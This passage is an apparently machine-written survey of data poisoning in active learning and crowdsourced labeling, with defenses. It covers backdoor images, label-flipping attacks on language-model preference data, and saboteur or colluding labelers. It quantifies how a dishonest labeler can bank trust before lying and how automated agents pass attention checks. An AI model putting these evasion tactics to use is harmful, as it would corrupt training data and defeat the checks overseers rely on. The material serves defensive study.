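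The best evidence on backdoors comes from Zhi and colleagues, who included random selection as a baseline. The figures below are for their most effective type of alteration, with 1 percent of the pool poisoned.

| Query strategy | CIFAR-10: poison selected | CIFAR-10: attack success | House numbers: poison selected | House numbers: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9% | 20% | 11% | 84% |
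| Margin | 27% | 38% | 24% | 91% |
| Entropy | 74% | 48% | 86% | 94% |
| Least confidence | 82% | 52% | 89% | 94% |

Random selection makes a large difference on CIFAR-10 but a small one on the house numbers, where about a tenth of the poison was enough for the attack to succeed. Keeping the model's parameters secret should help about as much. When the attacker prepared images using a different model, uncertainty strategies selected no more poison than random selection did, and the attack succeeded about equally often under both.

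Zhi and colleagues also suggest randomizing among several query strategies, but they did not test this, and it may only delay the attack. The CIFAR-10 pool apparently held 10,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the first batch held 100 images. Least-confidence selection chose 82 poisoned images for that batch. If a project used least confidence to choose only 25 of the images in each batch, poisoned images could still fill most of those 25 places for several rounds.

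These numbers also suggest a simpler check, counting the labels in each batch, which requires no trusted data. The poisoned images all belong to one class, so at least 82 of the first 100 labels would have been the same, when a typical class would account for about ten. However, this check would not catch poison that arrives a little at a time, and Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues found that an attack spread over several rounds of retraining can also succeed.

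A diversity strategy should avoid filling a batch with similar images, but there is little evidence that it stops backdoors. Zhi and colleagues left such strategies for future work and think they may be vulnerable too. Lin and colleagues used one in their poisoning test, but reported overall accuracy instead of whether the targeted image was protected. *Balancing Uncertainty and Diversity of Samples* (2026), which proposes a newer way to combine uncertainty and diversity, acknowledges that active learning may be vulnerable to poisoning and leaves protection to later work.

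### Inspecting the model's features

Another defense is to look for poison in the network's internal representation of the training items. One such check finds an item's $k$ nearest neighbors there and removes the item if its label is not the most common one among them. This suits the clean-label attack described earlier, in which an image labeled "frog" is close to airplanes in the representation. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) tested the check against such an attack. Stopping the attack completely required a $k$ above 150 and removed more than 70 items, 45 of them clean.

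The check usually failed when there were more poisoned items than items from the target's true class. An active learning project can run into this failure early on, when it may have only ten labels per class and may not have 150 labels to compare.

Other methods look for groups of items. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) clusters the items labeled benign, assumes that the largest cluster is clean, and gradually adds the clusters that best fit a model trained on the clean data. This makes sense if poisoned items form small, unusual clusters. But active learning deliberately requests labels for unusual items, and Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues warn that filtering them out may remove what the model most needs to learn.

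*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) reports better results for choosing a clean subset of a training set that already has labels. On CIFAR-10, models trained on the subset kept high accuracy, and the attack succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. With only 1 percent of the data poisoned, the method was slightly more likely to let some poisoned items through, because the network learns a rarer pattern more slowly and those items stand out less. This harder case is the most relevant one, because Zhi and colleagues used no dose above 1 percent.

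Another option is to train the network to ignore small changes to images. When Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, their attack's success rate fell from above 60 percent to between 16 and 23 percent, but accuracy on ordinary images also fell by about 5 points.

### Labelers who compare a language model's answers

The labelers are honest in the backdoor attacks above, but recent work on language models considers attackers who are labelers themselves. Developers often train these models on preference labels. To make one, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The developers use the labels to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

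In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) study how many labels a malicious labeler must reverse to get a chosen result. The attacker can't change prompts or answers. In the simpler version of their analysis, the reward is a weighted sum of $n$ fixed features of an answer, and training fits the $n$ weights to $N$ comparisons. When $N$ is much larger than $n$, many different sets of labels produce the same weights, so an attacker can look for the set that requires the fewest reversals. Kusaka and colleagues prove lower and upper bounds on this minimum number of reversals, assuming the attacker can shift the probability of each label by any amount. A developer can use the lower bound to estimate which reward models a given number of untrusted labels could produce.

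*SAFER* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which reversing 0.3 percent of preference labels was enough to manipulate a model and get past conventional defenses. If one labeler in eleven reversed all of those labels, they would make up only 3.3 percent of his answers. A trust score based on agreement would hardly reveal this, because honest people often disagree about which answer is better. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) attributes the ordinary noise in preference labels to difficult comparisons, a shortage of experts and systematic differences between labelers.

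*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) offers some evidence to the contrary, citing a 2025 proof that an attacker may need many poisoned comparisons to mislead this kind of training. But that proof covers an attacker who adds new comparisons, not a labeler who reverses existing ones.

A secured set of trusted comparisons would have the same weakness as a secured set of images. If an attacker targets the model's answers on one subject that makes up 1 percent of the comparisons, the reward model's overall accuracy can fall by at most 1 percentage point. *SAFER* instead examines interpretable features inside the reward model to find individual preference labels that look wrong or have an unusually large influence on the model.

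## Whether labeler scores and secured sets can be kept trustworthy

Trust scores and performance checks both depend on assumptions that can fail without anyone noticing. A trust score is useful only if the same person, with the same intentions, keeps using the account. Performance checks need a secured set with correct labels that attackers can't influence.

### A good record can hide later lies

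Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, describe crowd workers who label the first few items accurately and the rest at random. A saboteur has even more reason to start accurately, because good early labels can make later false ones more likely to be trusted.

The Beta score shows how much he can spend. Suppose a project keeps a separate score for airplanes, starts everyone at Beta(8, 2), and excludes anyone who falls below 0.70. Dan answers $r$ test airplanes correctly and then starts calling every airplane a frog. After $w$ wrong answers his score is $(8+r)/(10+r+w)$, which is below 0.70 once

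$$w > \tfrac{3}{7}(8+r) - 2.$$

Every seven right answers let him give about three more wrong ones.

The project can shorten the delay by discounting old answers. Before adding each new answer, it multiplies both counts by a number $\lambda$ slightly below 1:

$$a \leftarrow \lambda a + x, \qquad b \leftarrow \lambda b + (1-x),$$

where $x$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table uses $\lambda = 0.95$.

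| Right answers before Dan starts lying | Wrong answers before exclusion, full record | Wrong answers before exclusion, discounted record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 40 | 19 | 7 |
| 200 | 88 | 7 |

If a labeler is tested on one in ten of the airplanes he labels, 88 wrong test answers mean about 880 false labels, and 7 mean about 70.

Discounting makes the score noisier. An honest labeler who is right 80 percent of the time will have a discounted score below 0.70 about 7 percent of the time. With a full record of 200 tests, the chance is about 0.01 percent. It would be safer to respond to a low discounted score by sending the labeler more test questions than by excluding them.

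Projects that send calculations to strangers' computers face a similar choice. *Coping with Unreliable Workers in Internet-based Computing* (2013) considers four reputation formulas for such projects, including an exponential one that reacts faster than a linear one.

### Groups who agree on wrong answers

When a project judges labelers by comparing their labels, a group can coordinate its answers so that its members agree. Jagabathula and colleagues designed two penalties for two-class tasks in which honest labelers outnumber dishonest ones. Both penalties use only the items on which labelers disagree.

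For each disputed item, the soft penalty divides one point among the people who gave one label and another point among those who gave the other. If four people answer "airplane" and one answers "frog", the four get a quarter of a point each and the fifth gets a whole point. A labeler's penalty is their average over disputed items.

Colluders can beat this rule. Suppose 20 honest people label 100 images without mistakes, 15 images each, so that every image has three honest labels. Four colluders give every image the wrong label. The honest labelers' average penalty is 1/3 and the colluders' is 1/4, so a project that removes the people with the highest penalties will remove honest labelers.

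The hard penalty assigns each point to one person, spreading the points as evenly as possible, and adds up each person's points instead of averaging them. In the example, 20 honest people share 100 points, at 5 each, and four colluders share another 100, at 25 each. A majority vote would get every label wrong, but the project gets every label right if, for each image, it accepts the answer of whichever of the two penalized people has fewer points in total.

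Jagabathula and colleagues prove that, with these honest labelers, four colluders could spoil at most 40 of the 100 images, whatever strategy they used. They also prove that some damage is unavoidable. If a colluder contradicts the only honest person who labeled some items, the labels have the same symmetry that makes Dawid and Skene's method fail.

They tested both penalties on five real datasets with six methods of combining labels. Using the hard penalty to remove up to ten workers improved accuracy by a relative 9.8 percent on average. Most of that gain came from one method, which does badly when people label unequal numbers of items and whose accuracy rose by 30.2 percent. For majority voting, mean accuracy rose from 78.8 to 81.7 percent. These figures use whichever number of removals worked best, and a project without known answers couldn't determine that number.

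In a simulation with about 30 adversaries among 100 workers, 70 to 94 percent of the workers removed were either adversaries or honest workers with accuracy below 85 percent. These two groups made up roughly half of the crowd, so removing workers at random would have given about 50 percent.

*Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* describes an algorithm that can estimate workers' error rates even if almost half of them collude perfectly. If most labelers are dishonest, a project needs to label some items itself, as in the method of Steinhardt and colleagues.

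### One person with several accounts

These guarantees are about accounts, and one person may control several. Jagabathula and colleagues note that payment makes this harder, because an attacker would have to forge financial details such as credit cards. But an attacker can also buy accounts. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that people have advertised Mechanical Turk worker IDs for sale on Facebook. A bought account may come with a long honest record, which causes the same delay as when Dan turns dishonest.

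New accounts also let false labels through. A newcomer who starts at Beta(8, 2) and lies about every airplane is removed after two tests, but if one label in ten is a test, he has supplied about 20 false labels by then. If he returns under nine more names, the total is about 200. A project can prevent most of this by holding back a newcomer's labels until he has passed enough tests.

Shared mistakes can reveal linked accounts. Two independent labelers who are each wrong on 5 percent of images should both be wrong on about one image in 400. If they have labeled 200 of the same images and share ten mistakes, their mistakes are not independent. The accounts may be linked, or the images may just be hard, since honest labelers share mistakes too, as the Upwork labelers did. Shared mistakes on images that everyone else got right are better evidence of a link.

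### Labelers who answer with language models

Many crowd workers now use language models. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, researchers asked 161 workers on Prolific, a platform for recruiting study participants, to summarize scientific abstracts. A classifier estimated that about a third of them had used a model. In a second experiment, asking workers directly not to use one and showing the text as an image reduced estimated use from 27.6 to 15.9 percent. The data are from 2023, and workers have more reason to use a model for summarizing than for clicking on a label. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) found that 45 percent of participants in a Prolific pilot study tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question, though some of them may not have been using a model.

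Automated agents can also complete whole tasks. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers designed attention checks to catch inattentive people, but language models can follow complex instructions. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an automated respondent that passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 attention-check trials.

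Researchers disagree about how often AI agents answer online surveys. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, chose five tests that people rarely fail and gave them to respondents on seven platforms. The share who failed at least one ranged from 6 percent on Prolific to 41 percent on Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4 percent of people tested in person. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for Prolific and another of whom used to advise it, argue that Westwood and others overstate the threat. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* quotes the geographer Natalia Pinzón, who sees coordinated human fraud as part of a broader problem.

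The tests caught every agent whose designers didn't know what the tests were, but never caught an agent whose designer knew them in full and could practice on the survey. That agent cost $6.23 per survey to run, more than the $1 participants earned. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues recommend varying the tests, which is good advice for gold questions too. Their most effective test used typing patterns, so it would help little when people label images with a click. It may also miss someone who asks a model for the answer and then clicks it himself.

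A model may label ordinary images well, but labelers who copy it will all repeat its mistakes. Suppose half of a large crowd copies one model that is wrong on 5 percent of images. Three relabelers chosen at random will all be copying it one time in eight, so they will unanimously confirm a wrong label on at least 0.6 percent of images. If they erred independently at the same rate, this would happen on about 0.01 percent of images.

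*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for detecting copied answers. The project itself runs a model on the items and groups them by the model's answer. Within each group, it measures how much more often two labelers agree on the same item than on different items.

Suppose 80 percent of the images that the model calls frogs really are frogs. Two labelers who make no mistakes always agree on the same image, and their answers to two different images match 68 percent of the time, so their score is the difference, 0.32. A labeler who copies the model always answers "frog", which matches an honest labeler's answer 80 percent of the time whether the images are the same or different, so the score is 0.

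The method works best on people who copy or guess some of their answers without looking at the item. A saboteur looks at an item and then decides whether to cheat, and Zhang, Pang and colleagues acknowledge that catching someone who does this may require many verified answers.

A passed gold question still shows that whoever controls the account can get the right answer, with or without help. Passing several makes guessing an unlikely explanation if there are many classes. The chance of guessing five answers in a row is 1 in 100,000 with ten classes, but 1 in 32 with two. Screening for careless workers remains worthwhile. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers had to discard the answers of 23 of 41 crowd workers, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. But a pass doesn't show that a person answered, or that the next answer will be honest, because a saboteur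 could let a model label everything except the airplanes he wants to mislabel.

### Who labeled the secured set

Miller and colleagues point out that attackers may poison validation and test data as well as training data. If the secured set's labels come from the same crowd as the training labels, the model may score better on the check by learning the crowd's false labels.

Random mistakes in the secured set do little harm. If there are two classes and a share $e$ of the labels is wrong at random, the measured drop in accuracy is $1-2e$ times the true drop. With 5 percent of labels wrong, a 3-point drop looks like 2.7 points.

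False labels that match the attack are far worse. Suppose an attack makes the model misclassify a group that makes up a share $s$ of the secured set, and false labels on a share $m$ of the set agree with those misclassifications. If the model was right about the whole group before, measured accuracy falls by

$$(s-m) - m = s - 2m.$$

In a set of 1,000 images with ten seaplanes, five false labels are enough to hide an attack on all the seaplanes, even from a separate check on the seaplanes alone. If all ten seaplane labels are false, the attack raises measured accuracy by one percentage point.

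### Poison in a supposedly clean set

*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) measured how a few bad items in trusted data affect five defenses that rely on that data.

| Defense and measure | Clean set | Bad items added | Result | Guessing or no defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector: poisoned images caught | 99.95% | 1 in 100 | 3.11% | 50% |
| MNTD: score for recognizing poisoned models | 99.9 | 10 in 1,000 | 62.8 | 50 |
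| Neural Cleanse: attack success after repair | 18.8% | 30 in 1,000 | 62.7% | 97.4% |
| I-BAU: attack success after repair | 12.6% | 8 in 1,000 | 81.8% | 97.4% |
| MW-Net: accuracy when training labels are noisy | 91.2% | 20 in 100 | 81.8% | 70.0% |

The first four defenses target backdoors, and a few bad items in the trusted set severely weaken them. MW-Net, which uses trusted items to weight training labels, is closest to the problem of false labels. It still helped when a fifth of its trusted labels were wrong. None of the five defenses checks a model's performance, so the results don't show how quickly such a check would fail.

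Zeng and colleagues also asked 48 professional labelers to find the poison in sets of 1,000 images, a tenth of them poisoned. The labelers caught about 92 percent of the images with only a false label, but missed more than 86 percent of those in which only the image had changed. They also flagged 9 percent of the clean images. Inspection is therefore a reasonable way to find false labels in a secured set, but a project shouldn't delete everything the inspectors flag, because the flagged images are probably harder than average and removing them would make the model look better than it is.

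Zeng and colleagues propose Meta-Sift, which looks for a clean subset automatically. A model trained on clean data does badly on poisoned data, so Meta-Sift searches for a split in which a model trained on one part has high error on the other. It gives each item a weight, adjusts the weights during training, averages the results of several runs, and selects the items with the highest weights. Zeng and colleagues report that every selected item was clean under a wide range of attacks, and that defenses worked about as well with these items as with randomly chosen clean ones.

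The method in a more recent paper on choosing clean subsets, *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, let some poisoned items through. A secured set of items that a model fits easily may also be unrepresentative of the data, so accuracy on it could be misleadingly high.

### Keeping the set secret and up to date

Gold questions should never come from the secured set, because labelers see the questions and can share the answers. Images from a public benchmark are also a poor choice for the secured set, since anyone can download them. An attacker who knows what is in the set can target items unlike anything in it.

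Lin and colleagues refresh their secured set at a fixed interval, and bad items can enter at each refresh. A project should draw the new items at random, without using the query strategy. If 1 percent of the incoming images are poisoned, 1,000 random ones will include about ten, while an uncertainty strategy could pick many more. Ten poisoned images with correct labels can change measured accuracy by at most 1 point, but the table above shows that ten could be enough to ruin some backdoor defenses.

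Two trusted people should label each new item separately, with a third settling disagreements. If each of the two is wrong on 2 percent of items and they err independently, both will be wrong on about one item in 2,500. This at least doubles the cost of labeling, but it also prevents a single dishonest insider from adding a false label.

It also helps to replace only half of the secured set at a time and test the same model on both halves. A large difference in accuracy means that either the data have changed or some of the new labels are wrong. The comparison won't reveal a few wrong labels, such as five mislabeled seaplanes, because they barely change the accuracy.

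### Why repeated use leaks information

Every published result reveals a little about the secured set. Suppose the set has 1,000 items in two classes, and someone who has never seen them can submit lists of answers and learn how many are right. He submits 100 random lists and reverses every answer in those that score below half. Each list is now right about 51.3 percent of the time on average. If he takes a majority vote over $k$ such lists for a set of $n$ items, its expected accuracy on the set is approximately

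$$\Phi\bigl(0.8\sqrt{k/n}\bigr),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 lists this is 60 percent, and with 1,000 lists it is 79 percent. On new items, he would still be right only half the time.

A project's own staff do something similar, without bad intent, whenever they try several settings and keep the model that scores best on the secured set. The chosen model's score is then partly due to luck, as is the score of the best earlier model in a performance check.

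Labelers normally learn much less, but in the method of Lin and colleagues they can notice when relabeling requests arrive. A saboteur could add false labels until the requests start, then lie slightly less often. The project can make this harder by also sending random batches for relabeling, so that a request doesn't necessarily mean that an alarm was triggered. It needs a separate set of trusted items, not used in any earlier decision, to measure final accuracy.
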